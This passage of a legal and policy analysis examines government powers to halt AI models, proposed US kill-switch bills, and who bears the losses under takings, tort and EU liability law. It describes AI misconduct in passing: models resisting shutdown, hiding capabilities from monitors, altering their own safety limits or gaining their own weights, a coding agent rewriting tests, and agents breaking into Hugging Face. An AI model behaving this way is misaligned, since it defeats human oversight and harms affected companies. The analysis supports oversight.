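| EU national authorities | A system presents a risk and breaks the AI Act; a high-risk system is dangerous despite complying | Correction, withdrawal or recall, including disabling | Operators and their customers; authorities may reclaim their own costs after a breach if national law allows |
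| European Commission | Action on a general-purpose model is necessary and appropriate | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | The model's provider and its customers |
| Any South Korean central agency | Imminent harm to life or body | Emergency shutdown | The firm that shuts down and its customers |
| South Korea's Minister of Science and ICT | Breach of safety duties, found by investigation | Order to cease or correct the breach | The business in breach and its customers |
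| Vietnamese state agencies | Serious incident; for older systems, risk of serious harm | Suspension or recall; termination for older systems | Developers, providers and their customers |
| Chinese regulators | Refusal to correct a problem, or serious circumstances | Suspension of the service | The service provider and its customers |
| Californian courts, at the request of public lawyers | Licensee keeps using a system after losing its licence | Injunction | The licensee, which may also owe the authority's legal fees |
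| Texas vehicle regulator | Automated vehicle is not in safe operating condition | Suspension, revocation or restriction of its authorisation | The vehicle's operator and its customers |

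## What new powers to order a halt have been proposed?

The Commerce Department halted Claude Fable 5 with an export control whose legal basis was doubtful. In the following months, members of Congress proposed several bills specifically for dangerous AI models, but none had become law by early December 2026. Most are based on the idea that a developer must be able to shut down its model, but they differ on whether the company, a government department or a judge should decide when. The AI Kill Switch Act has the most detailed procedure but no provision for anyone's losses.

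### What would the AI Kill Switch Act require?

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 in the U.S. Congress on 23 July 2026. The bill would give the main role to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to make rules requiring certain companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. The companies would also have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it.

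The bill applies only to models developed with computing power that cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers a company only if the company operates one of these models, or a system that incorporates one, and offers it to others through an API or hosted service. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from "such technology" in the previous calendar year.

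That last condition may exclude new models. Claude Fable 5 earned nothing in 2025 because Anthropic released it in June 2026. If "such technology" means the particular model, the bill would not have covered Fable 5 during its first months on the market. If it means all the company's models above the cost threshold, Anthropic would probably have qualified. The Secretary has to update the definitions within 90 days and every year after that, and could clarify the phrase then.

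A large deployer might also qualify, because a software company that earns $500 million a year from a product built on another company's model operates "a system that incorporates" that model. Two companies could then owe duties for the same model, although only the developer can stop it for everyone. A developer that only publishes its weights for download probably falls outside the bill, since it offers no hosted service. When updating the definitions, the Secretary must consider how developers make weights available.

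The bill takes up the idea of graduated "deployment corrections" from O'Brien and colleagues. The measures it lists include slowing the model, limiting its computing power, disabling a capability, suspending the model, and moving operations that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version. But the Secretary only has to consider requiring them, along with the risk that they would disrupt critical infrastructure. The final rules could therefore require the four basic abilities but no measure milder than suspending an account.

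The bill also does not expressly require companies to test their shutdown methods. CISA would have 180 days after enactment to publish voluntary standards for shutting models down, so these could arrive three months after the binding rules were due. Under another clause, a violation caused by a technical defect would not count if the company corrected the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company that never tested its shutdown method and learned during an emergency that it didn't work could therefore argue that it had 30 days to repair it without penalty. Unless the Secretary's rules made testing compulsory, a company that paid for regular tests would gain no legal advantage from them.

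### When could Homeland Security order a halt?

The Secretary could order a halt only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The term covers a model's interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, or its concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. It also covers conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, and loss-of-control scenarios, in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include a model that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights without authorisation.

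Only the provision on unintended damage sets a minimum level of harm. Models sometimes pursue unintended goals in trivial ways. For example, a coding agent told to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests instead. Read literally, the definition of loss of control covers an agent that does this for a paying customer. An order would have to be proportionate to the incident, which limits what the Secretary could demand but not when the Secretary could intervene. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that kill switch proposals leave it unclear who decides, what gets shut off and when a shutdown is justified. The AI Kill Switch Act identifies who decides, but the objection about when a shutdown is justified is fair.

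A government halt order under the bill would still come too late for some emergencies. The graduated measures are meant for a "credible risk" of an incident, but the government could order a halt only after an incident had occurred. If tests showed that a model would explain how to make a pathogen, the Secretary could not order a halt until something worse had happened. Companies would also have 15 days to report an incident, so Homeland Security might not hear of it promptly unless someone else reported it.

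The bill would probably not have authorised the Fable 5 halt either. Researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards, but there was no public evidence that the model had escaped control or caused deaths or large losses. Since the bill leaves export law unchanged, Commerce could still send another developer the same kind of letter.

It is less clear how the bill would apply to the July intrusion at Hugging Face. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion, but their copy of the text is dated 13 July, before the disclosure. A covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that this one began in an internal OpenAI test of an unreleased model. OpenAI could argue that the incident was exempt. The government could answer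 that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents had broken into another company. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so the dispute might have to go to court while the agents were still active.

### What an order would involve

Before ordering a halt, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would then have to carry out the order, preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Homeland Security would check compliance by audit, inspection or other means, and report to Congress on the incident and the actions it had ordered. This is much more process than Anthropic received in June.

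The company would have 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and a failure to respond would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision. Appeals courts can normally suspend an order while they consider it, although a judge might hesitate to do so after the government had declared an emergency.

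A petition could thus take a week. If an order stopped all the models of a company with Anthropic's reported revenue of about $178 million a day, the company could lose about $1.2 billion in revenue before the Secretary had to answer, and winning the petition would not recover it.

The order has no expiry date. The bill also does not say what a company must prove before it can restart, and does not require the Secretary to review the order periodically. An interruption could therefore last much longer than the emergency. A renewable time limit would force officials to look at the evidence again, and would give deployers some idea of how long they would need to rely on a fallback.

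### Where would the losses fall?

The bill provides no compensation for a company that obeys an order, even if the Secretary or a court later decides that the order was mistaken. The company would also pay for its own shutdown methods, the staff who operate them, preserving data and notifying customers. CISA would need staff to write the rules, investigate incidents and check compliance, but the bill gives it no money for this work and no power to charge companies for it. The bill tells the Secretary to weigh only one compliance cost, the burden on small businesses, which matters little while the threshold is $500 million in revenue.

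Deployers would be entitled to know about an order and how it might affect them, but only after it was issued, when it might be too late to arrange a fallback. They could not petition the Secretary, because the bill gives that right only to the company subject to the order. If the online retailer in the earlier example kept losing sales at the same rate, it would lose about $4.7 million in a week. It could influence the petition only by persuading the developer to file a good one.

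The bill gives developers no protection from customers' claims. Standard contracts already give them most of the protection they need when the law requires a suspension, but a developer that had promised a large customer better terms would have to honour them or rely on another defence. The bill could also have protected companies that halt a model without an order, if they act in good faith and on evidence of a credible risk.

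The bill's confidentiality rule may also make it harder for customers to claim on their insurance. Nonpublic information that a company gives the Secretary would be exempt from federal, state and local freedom of information laws. The exemption is reasonable, since an incident report could teach attackers how to bypass a model's safeguards, but a deployer may need the same facts to show its insurer that an attack caused the outage. A court could still order disclosure in a lawsuit, but that would be a slow and expensive way for a small firm to support an insurance claim.

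It is also unclear who would pay for the backup systems included in the graduated measures. A developer can keep an earlier version of its own model available, but it can't adapt a hospital's software to a rival model or train a bank's staff to check payments by hand. Even if the rules required developers to be able to move customers to a backup, contracts would still have to specify who paid for the work at the customer's end.

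### Is $20 million a day enough?

A company that defied an emergency order would face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day. Other violations, such as failing to maintain a shutdown method, would carry up to $2 million a day. Because these caps are fixed, they would burden small developers much more than large ones. The first two rows of the table cover the case where an order stops everything the company sells.

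| Revenue affected by the order | Revenue per day | $20 million as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| All the revenue of a company earning $65 billion a year | $178 million | 11% |
| All the revenue of a company earning $500 million a year | $1.4 million | About 15 times |
| One model bringing in half of the larger company's revenue | $89 million | 22% |
| One model bringing in a tenth of the larger company's revenue | $17.8 million | 112% |

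The penalty equals a day's revenue for a company earning $7.3 billion a year. A company that earns more might find it cheaper to keep the model running and pay, if it considered only revenue. It would lose less revenue by obeying if the order covered just one model and customers could switch to its others.

Profit is a better guide to what a company gains by defying a halt, because running a model costs money. If the larger company kept less than 11 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving its customers, it would lose money by defying even a total halt. The Secretary could impose the maximum penalty only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and would have to consider factors such as good faith and previous violations.

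The European Union's maximum fine is larger at first. For the same company, it would be 3% of annual turnover, or $1.95 billion. The American penalty would not reach that amount until the 98th day of noncompliance.

A court order would probably be more effective than either. The bill lets the Secretary refer an actual or expected violation to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal court for "appropriate relief". If the company defied a court-ordered halt, its executives would risk being held in contempt. The fixed penalty matters more in the hours or days before a court acts, when a halt would do the most good.

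The lower penalty could be a stronger incentive to prepare. At $2 million a day, a company that went a year without the required abilities could owe $730 million. Even a very large developer could probably build and staff a shutdown method for less. The incentive would be much weaker if the company could call the missing ability a technical defect and use the 30-day grace period.

### Should the company keep the decision?

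Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch for advanced AI models sold in the United States. Kennedy said that the developer, rather than the federal government, would be responsible for activating the switch, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 16 September he tried to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected.

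Paul argued that a broad requirement could affect AI throughout the economy, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy rejected this because another study could delay action. The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* reports that Kennedy called his bill imperfect but necessary.

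The thresholds in the AI Kill Switch Act partly answer Paul's objection, because a small firm with its own prescription software would not have to comply. But the disruption he worried about could still happen. If a hospital's prescription tool used a frontier model, the tool would stop working when the developer stopped the model, regardless of the hospital's size. A halt order could require the developer to keep approved medical users connected, but the bill does not guarantee them access.

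Kennedy's approach is faster because a developer sees the first alerts, knows which machines are involved and can act without consulting three government departments. The agents in the July intrusion obtained working Hugging Face credentials within half an hour, so no government order would have come in time, even if the Secretary had learned of the intrusion immediately. Under any of these bills, quick halts will therefore have to rely on company staff or automatic monitors.

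One reason not to leave the decision to the company alone is that it loses revenue as soon as it stops a model, while people outside the company may suffer much of the harm if it doesn't. In *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, from his office, Rep. Ted Lieu argues that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. Under Kennedy's bill, a developer that could stop a dangerous model but chose not to might break no rule.

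An official who orders a halt does not pay for the interruption but may be blamed for a disaster that a halt could have prevented, so officials could order too many halts. An administration could also use the power to punish a company it disliked or to help a competitor. The AI Kill Switch Act offers some protection by requiring consultation and a report to Congress, and by allowing judicial review. Misuse of a smaller power in the bill might be harder to prevent. Companies would have to be able to suspend any account or pattern of use that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of a covered incident or of a breach of the law or the company's own terms. The Secretary would still need an emergency order to compel a suspension. But once companies had this ability, officials could informally ask them to use it, and a company that depended on the government's goodwill might agree.

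Even if the government can order a halt, the company's staff still control the machines. DW objects that the AI Kill Switch Act would rely on the cooperation of profit-driven companies, and notes concerns that a sufficiently sophisticated model could bypass the switch. The Act's text supports the first point, since the company would carry out every method of halting a system and the department would verify compliance afterwards. An order can overcome a company's reluctance but not a lack of technical ability.

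The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a mandatory switch would itself be dangerous. An attacker or rogue model that gained control of a switch that could cut off every customer could disable thousands of services at once. But developers can already refuse all requests, so the requirement might not add much danger. The risk would be greater if officials demanded their own remote connection to the switch, but the AI Kill Switch Act does not require one. Requiring two people to approve a full shutdown would make the switch harder to abuse but would also slow the response.

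### An order from Commerce or a judge

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would give the Secretary of Commerce the power to order a halt. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July with supporters including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill's duties for developers increase with their size and include a risk-management framework, independent audits, incident reporting and ongoing assessments.

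Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the Secretary could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, deployment or internal use after finding that the activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Unlike the test in the AI Kill Switch Act, this one concerns future harm, so a halt could begin before anyone was hurt. The order could also cover a model used only inside a company, so it fits the Hugging Face intrusion better. But "imminent" might exclude a serious danger that would take months to develop, and officials might have to rely on disputed forecasts rather than a past event.

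WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that a company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. Criminal liability could deter the largest developers more than a fixed fine, because executives could not treat it as a business expense. The bill would also create an under secretary for AI security, who could license independent organisations to assess companies' practices and responses to risks. These organisations might find that a shutdown method did not work, even if the company had never tested it.

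Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed in August to add language to the bill on keeping models contained and for a committee to consider the bill in September. Better containment could reduce the need for emergency halts, but the developer would pay for it whether or not an emergency occurred.

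In autumn 2026, Anthropic gave members of Congress a private draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would be the only federal agency that could seek a halt, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to order one. It would have to show that the model might foreseeably cause over $1 billion of damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, in the near future through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

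A judge could make it harder for the government to act on weak or secret evidence. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this proposal because it received an order without a detailed explanation in June. The delay could be short, since federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours in urgent cases. But the government would need its evidence ready, and a judge without technical staff might struggle to assess it. Outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. This is faster than the 15 days the AI Kill Switch Act allows companies, but still slow for an agent already attacking a network.

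The damage threshold in Anthropic's proposal could also exclude serious cases. A cyberattack expected to cost $900 million and injure nobody would not qualify, although that is nine times the $100 million threshold in the AI Kill Switch Act. Anthropic's threshold applies to damage that might happen and the Act's to damage that already has, but Anthropic's proposal would still leave the AI company to decide for itself whether to halt in many emergencies that would be very costly to outsiders.

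Involving a court would not by itself settle who pays. A private party that obtains a temporary order in a federal court normally has to provide security, which can compensate the other side if the order proves wrong. The federal government is exempt. Unless Anthropic's bill changed that exemption, a developer could get a mistaken order lifted and still have no fund from which to recover its losses. Neither Crowell & Moring's summary of the FRONTIER Act nor Baker Botts' summary of Anthropic's draft mentions compensation for developers or their customers.

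The four proposals differ most in their triggers:

| Proposal | Who decides on a halt | Trigger | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials | A covered incident has occurred | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | The developer's own judgement | Blocked from fast passage in the Senate |
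| FRONTIER Act | Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in the House; Trahan is revising it |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage | Private draft |

### Could states demand more?

The original FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Developers would follow one set of rules instead of 50, which would reduce their readiness costs, but states could not strengthen the rules in those areas if the federal ones proved too weak. As described in Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the restriction does not mention halt orders. A state might therefore keep or create the power to order a halt but be unable to require the incident reports it would use to decide when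 to order one.

On 19 November, Trahan outlined a revised bill that would instead override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. She had not yet published the bill's text.

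Lieu also wants federal rules to act as a minimum, and told Bloomberg Government in November that he would reject a bill that prevented states from going further. His AI Kill Switch Act overrides state law only on the release of confidential information, so a state could apparently require the shutdown tests that the bill omits. He is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

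A minimum standard can become the usual standard. A developer that pays for more frequent exercises or better fallbacks has higher costs than a competitor that does only what the law requires, and customers may not notice the difference until there is an emergency. States can raise the standard only if they have the expertise and political support to do so. Federal rules could instead become stricter over time, since the AI Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary to make the shutdown rules again every year, but the bill does not require each version to be stronger than the last.

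### Outlines, bans and data centres

The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 19 November 2026) announces only an outline, from two Democrats and a Republican. The outline gives no one any authority until its sponsors turn it into a bill and Congress passes it. Senator Mark Warner's separate proposal of the same name would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lead the testing and verification of models.

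Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, would require companies to hold a charter to operate. Under her National AI Charter Act, released as a framework in October, Congress would approve charters for companies worth at least $1 billion, and a new federal authority would charter smaller ones. High-risk systems would need federal approval before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that charter fees would fund the authority. The fees would give the regulator income that the AI Kill Switch Act does not provide, but they would not reimburse businesses for an interruption.

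The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would bar the release of AI that meets its definition of superintelligence and pause advanced development until Congress had created an agency to protect the public. One criterion in the definition is the ability to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down. The ban is meant to prevent companies from releasing a model that nobody could halt, rather than to prepare for a halt. It would do little about an ordinary commercial model that developed a dangerous fault after release.

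Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also focused on the period before release. On 30 November he outlined legislation that would require companies to assess risks before training advanced models or using them internally. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that his proposals include independent testing, with government authority to block models deemed unsafe. Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A delay at that stage loses the developer time and revenue but does not interrupt a service that customers already use. Casar replied that a slowdown was not enough and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

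California tried to legislate for shutdowns two years earlier. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* describes the state's SB 1047 as the most direct attempt to create kill switches accessible to government. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down models that cost more than $100 million to train, the same sum as in the AI Kill Switch Act. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it focused on the most expensive models without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. The newer federal bill is open to much the same criticism, since it would exclude a cheaper model controlling a power station but could cover an expensive one that wrote advertisements.

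A proposed UK amendment would let officials halt AI systems by shutting down data centres. This could work when a developer refused to cooperate or had lost control of its systems. It is also the least precise method, because a data centre may hold the machines of many customers, including some that have nothing to do with AI. Those customers and the data centre's operator would be among the first to lose money. A shutdown in Britain would not stop copies of a model in other countries, and a developer could often redirect British users to them within minutes. Officials might therefore impose large losses on unrelated businesses without halting the model, unless they also blocked access to it or got the developer's help.

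### The chances of enactment

Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the current session ends on 3 January 2027. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Speaker Mike Johnson had said in September that Congress should not rush AI legislation. If the bill does not pass, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. Lieu will then be in a stronger position, because House Democrats have elected him chair of their caucus and their party will control both chambers.

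The Democrats will still need Republican support. Lau and colleagues give them 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. They would need 60 votes to end a Senate filibuster and two-thirds of both chambers to override a presidential veto. As Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) points out, Congress is therefore unlikely to enact a different AI policy without President Trump's signature. In September, Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

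Bipartisan support gives the halt bills a somewhat better chance of passing than the proposed ban on superintelligence. Moran, the Republican sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, will co-chair a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation with two Democrats. The caucus plans to investigate the causes of AI failures and advise Congress on how to respond, but it will have no power to order a halt.

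## Must the state pay for a halt it orders?

The state usually does not have to pay. The AI Kill Switch Act would provide no compensation for a halt, so a developer or deployer seeking it would have to rely on general law. In the United States and the European Union, that law rarely requires payment when officials had good reason for the order. Even if an order is unlawful, a court might cancel it without awarding any money. The lawsuit over Claude Fable 5 ended without a ruling, and no court appears to have decided whether a government owes money for halting an AI model, so any application of older cases to AI is an inference.

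Whether the state must pay depends largely on whether the order was lawful and necessary. Suppose an agency makes a developer withdraw a model because tests suggest it will explain how to make a pathogen. If the model would have done so, the order was justified. If the tests were faulty but officials had good reason to trust them, the order was reasonable but unnecessary. If the agency had no power to issue the order, it was unlawful, even if the danger was real.

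### Does a halt take the developer's property?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". The clearest example is land seized for a road, but officials can also "take" property by restricting its use too severely. Since *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), courts have usually judged such restrictions by weighing the owner's economic loss, what the owner could reasonably expect when it invested, and the character of the government's action.

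A developer would struggle to meet this test after a short halt, because it keeps the model's weights, can sell its other models and may be allowed to resume the halted one. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, and the Fable 5 suspension lasted only 18 days. The developer could reply that a frontier model, unlike land, may be obsolete within 32 months.

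The government may owe no compensation even for a severe loss if it was protecting the public. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia's state entomologist had ordered landowners to fell ornamental red cedars because the trees carried a fungus that ruined apple orchards, though it did the cedars no harm. The owners received $100 for the cost of removal and could keep the timber, but got nothing for the standing trees or their land's lost value. Justice Stone upheld the order. He reasoned that Virginia had to sacrifice either the cedars or the apples, since doing nothing would also have been a choice, and that the legislature could decide which was worth more to the public.

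The cedar owners relied on due process rather than the takings clause, but governments still cite the case for their "police power", the general power to protect health, safety and welfare. An agency could use Stone's reasoning to defend halting a model that helped criminals attack banks, even if the developer had done nothing illegal. The developer would have a stronger argument than the cedar owners in one respect, because they could go to court before they had to cut anything down, whereas an emergency order would stop the model before the developer could argue its case.

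A separate line of cases concerns emergencies. On 31 December 1941, as Japanese troops entered Manila, US Army engineers demolished the oil terminals of Caltex and other companies to keep them from the enemy. The government later paid for fuel and vehicles the Army had used or destroyed, but refused to pay for the terminals. In *United States v. Caltex (Philippines), Inc.*, Chief Justice Vinson (1952) held that the government owed nothing for the terminals because the Army had destroyed them rather than taken them over for its own use. He distinguished earlier cases in which the government had requisitioned equipment and then used it.

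That distinction could matter for AI. A government that only switches a model off resembles the Army at the terminals. If it stopped the commercial service and then ran the model for its own agencies, the developer would have a much stronger claim to compensation.

### The house in McKinney

The most detailed recent decision arose from a police operation in McKinney, Texas, in 2020. Officers used explosives, armoured vehicles and gas grenades against an armed fugitive hiding in Vicki Baker's house. Baker had done nothing wrong, her insurance did not cover damage by the police, and a jury put her loss at nearly $60,000. In *Baker v. City of McKinney* (2023), Judge Stephen Higginson, writing for the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the city owed her nothing under the Fifth Amendment because the damage was objectively necessary in an active emergency to prevent imminent harm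 to people.

Higginson rejected the city's broader argument that governments never owe compensation when they use the police power. He also declined to define the limits of the emergency exception, so a developer could still argue for compensation on several grounds. In the bank example, it could argue that *Baker* does not cover the halt because the fraudulent payments the model let through put nobody in physical danger. But many of the old cases Higginson relied on involved fires that threatened property as well as lives. Even for the pathogen model, the developer could dispute whether harm was imminent if a criminal would still have needed months in a laboratory. It could also claim compensation for any period after it had fixed the fault, because the halt was no longer necessary.

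It is less clear whether the state must pay when it makes a reasonable mistake about the danger. Vinson cited a 1909 case in which the owners of a Cuban factory recovered nothing after American soldiers destroyed it because they thought it harboured a contagious disease. An Iowa judgment of 1874, which Higginson quotes, made officials responsible only if they acted without "apparent and reasonable necessity". Both suggest that a reasonable belief in the danger is enough to avoid liability. But "objectively necessary" could mean that the danger must have been real, and *Baker* did not settle the point because Baker accepted that the damage had been necessary. A developer whose model turned out to be safe would have its best chance of compensation if it argued for that stricter reading.

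The exception is contested. When the Fifth Circuit refused to rehear the case, Judges Elrod and Oldham dissented, saying they were unsure that it existed. Baker's lawyers at the Institute for Justice (2024) called the Fifth Circuit's rule a "middle road" and asked the Supreme Court to review it, but the Court declined. Baker then won nearly the same sum under the Texas constitution. According to Bloomberg Law's *SWAT Team Property Damages Get Support From Fifth Circuit Judges* (2026), appeal judges signalled support for that award in March. A state that halts a model may therefore owe compensation under its own constitution even if the federal one requires none.

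For a federal halt, a less generous precedent probably matters more. Takings claims against the federal government for more than $10,000 normally go to the Court of Federal Claims, with appeals to the Federal Circuit. Higginson lists the Federal Circuit's *AmeriSource v. United States* (2008) among the decisions that accept the broad police-power rule he rejected. In that case, the government seized a wholesaler's drugs as evidence against someone else and kept them until they expired. The wholesaler was innocent but recovered nothing. A developer might lose under this precedent without the court considering whether there had been an emergency.

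Federal courts generally treat an act as a taking only if the officials had authority for it. A developer that proved an order was wholly outside an agency's powers might therefore defeat its own claim for compensation. *Del-Rio Drilling v. United States* (1998) makes this less likely, because it treats officials as authorised if they acted within their general duties, even if they misread the law. Commerce officials who misunderstood the word "export" would probably still count as authorised.

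### Can a developer sue for a careless order?

A developer might instead claim that officials were negligent. Nobody can sue the US government without its consent, but Congress consented to many such claims in the Federal Tort Claims Act. Subject to exceptions, the Act makes the government liable for its employees' wrongs to the extent that a private employer would be under state law (Congressional Research Service, 2001).

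The discretionary-function exception is the main obstacle. According to LSU Law Center's *Discretionary Acts*, it exists to stop judges from using negligence claims to second-guess decisions based on social, economic and political policy. Courts first ask whether the official had a choice. If a law or regulation required a specific action, the exception does not apply. Otherwise, they ask whether the choice was the kind that involves policy. If it was, the government is immune even if the official abused their discretion.

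In *United States v. Gaubert*, Justice White (1991) held that this protection could cover day-to-day management decisions as well as high-level planning. A shareholder in a failed savings bank had complained that federal regulators were careless when they took part in running it. Deciding whether to halt a model, how widely and for how long involves weighing safety against economic harm, so a court would probably treat all three as protected choices. The government could then escape liability even for a careless halt. A negligence claim over a reasonable order that proved unnecessary would fail anyway, because nobody had been careless.

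Officials lose this protection if they ignore a mandatory rule. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed the family of a baby who caught polio from a vaccine to sue because they alleged that regulators had approved it without following compulsory safety procedures. The Congressional Research Service's *North Dakota v. United States* (2024) describes the state's lawsuit over the Army Corps of Engineers' handling of federal land during the Dakota Access Pipeline protests. A judge awarded the state nearly $28 million in 2025 after finding that the Corps had not followed its own permit procedure.

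The AI Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to consult before ordering a halt. If the Secretary skipped this mandatory step, the discretionary-function exception might not apply. The developer would still have to show that consultation would have prevented its loss, and that a private company could be liable for comparable conduct. The Tort Claims Act also excludes claims for interference with contracts, and claims that arise from officials carefully carrying out a statute or regulation that later proves invalid.

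A developer that can't get damages can still ask a court to cancel the order, but that may not help much. Perez gives the example of the Interior Department, which banned deepwater drilling for six months after the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster in 2010. A judge blocked the ban because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another to the same effect. The judge held it in contempt and awarded more than $500,000 in legal fees, but an appeals court reversed that decision because the injunction covered only the first order. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. An agency that lost a case over an AI model could likewise issue a new order with better reasons while the model was still offline.

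### When a judge orders the halt

A private claimant, such as a company whose network an agent is attacking, can ask a judge for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until trial. The claimant must show that irreparable harm is likely. Perez notes that the Supreme Court does not consider a possibility of harm enough, which makes it difficult to halt a model over an improbable but enormous catastrophe.

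Rule 65(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires the claimant to provide security in an amount set by the judge. If a hospital group posts $5 million, the halt costs the developer $40 million, and the developer wins at trial, the developer can normally recover at most $5 million. In *W.R. Grace v. Local Union 759* (1983), the Supreme Court said that a party injured by a mistaken injunction has no claim for damages without a bond.

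Judges sometimes require only token security, especially from claimants who are poor or acting in the public interest. Requiring enough to cover the developer's full losses would often make a halt impossible to obtain, because few victims could guarantee a large developer's daily revenue. The federal government's exemption from posting security does not extend to states, so a state attorney general seeking a halt in federal court would have to persuade the judge to keep the sum low.

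In English courts, a private claimant seeking an injunction normally gives an "undertaking in damages" instead of a deposit, promising to pay for losses if the court later decides that it should not have granted the injunction. In *FSA v Sinaloa Gold* (2013), Britain's financial regulator had frozen the assets of companies it suspected of selling shares illegally. Barclays, which held some of their accounts, wanted the regulator to promise to cover the bank's losses, but the UK Supreme Court refused to require this. Lord Mance reasoned that a private claimant seeks its own advantage and should accept the risk, whereas a public authority has a duty to enforce the law and might hold back if each mistake threatened its budget.

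In unusual circumstances, a judge can still demand an undertaking from an authority. The regulator was also willing to pay what outsiders spent complying with the freeze, but not their other losses. If a court applied the same approach to an AI halt, a cloud host might recover what it paid staff to disconnect the servers, but not the income it lost while the servers were idle.

### The European Union's "sufficiently serious breach"

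EU law requires the Union to compensate for damage its institutions cause, but only if the claimant shows that an institution broke a rule intended to give rights to individuals, that the breach was sufficiently serious, and that it directly caused the loss. Where the institution has discretion, a breach is normally serious enough only if the institution manifestly and gravely disregarded the limits on that discretion. Where it has little or no discretion, breaking the rule may be enough.

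The EU's highest court set out this test in *Bergaderm* (2000), which also concerned a precaution against a suspected danger. The European Commission had limited the use in sun oil of substances that might cause cancer. Bergaderm, which made such an oil, went into liquidation and sued for its losses, but the court found no sufficiently serious breach.

The Commission has considerable discretion over when to ask a provider to withdraw a general-purpose model. If it acted on credible tests that later proved wrong, the provider would probably recover nothing. The provider would have a better claim if the Commission obviously breached procedure, for example by ignoring its right to a hearing beforehand, which applies unless the matter is too urgent.

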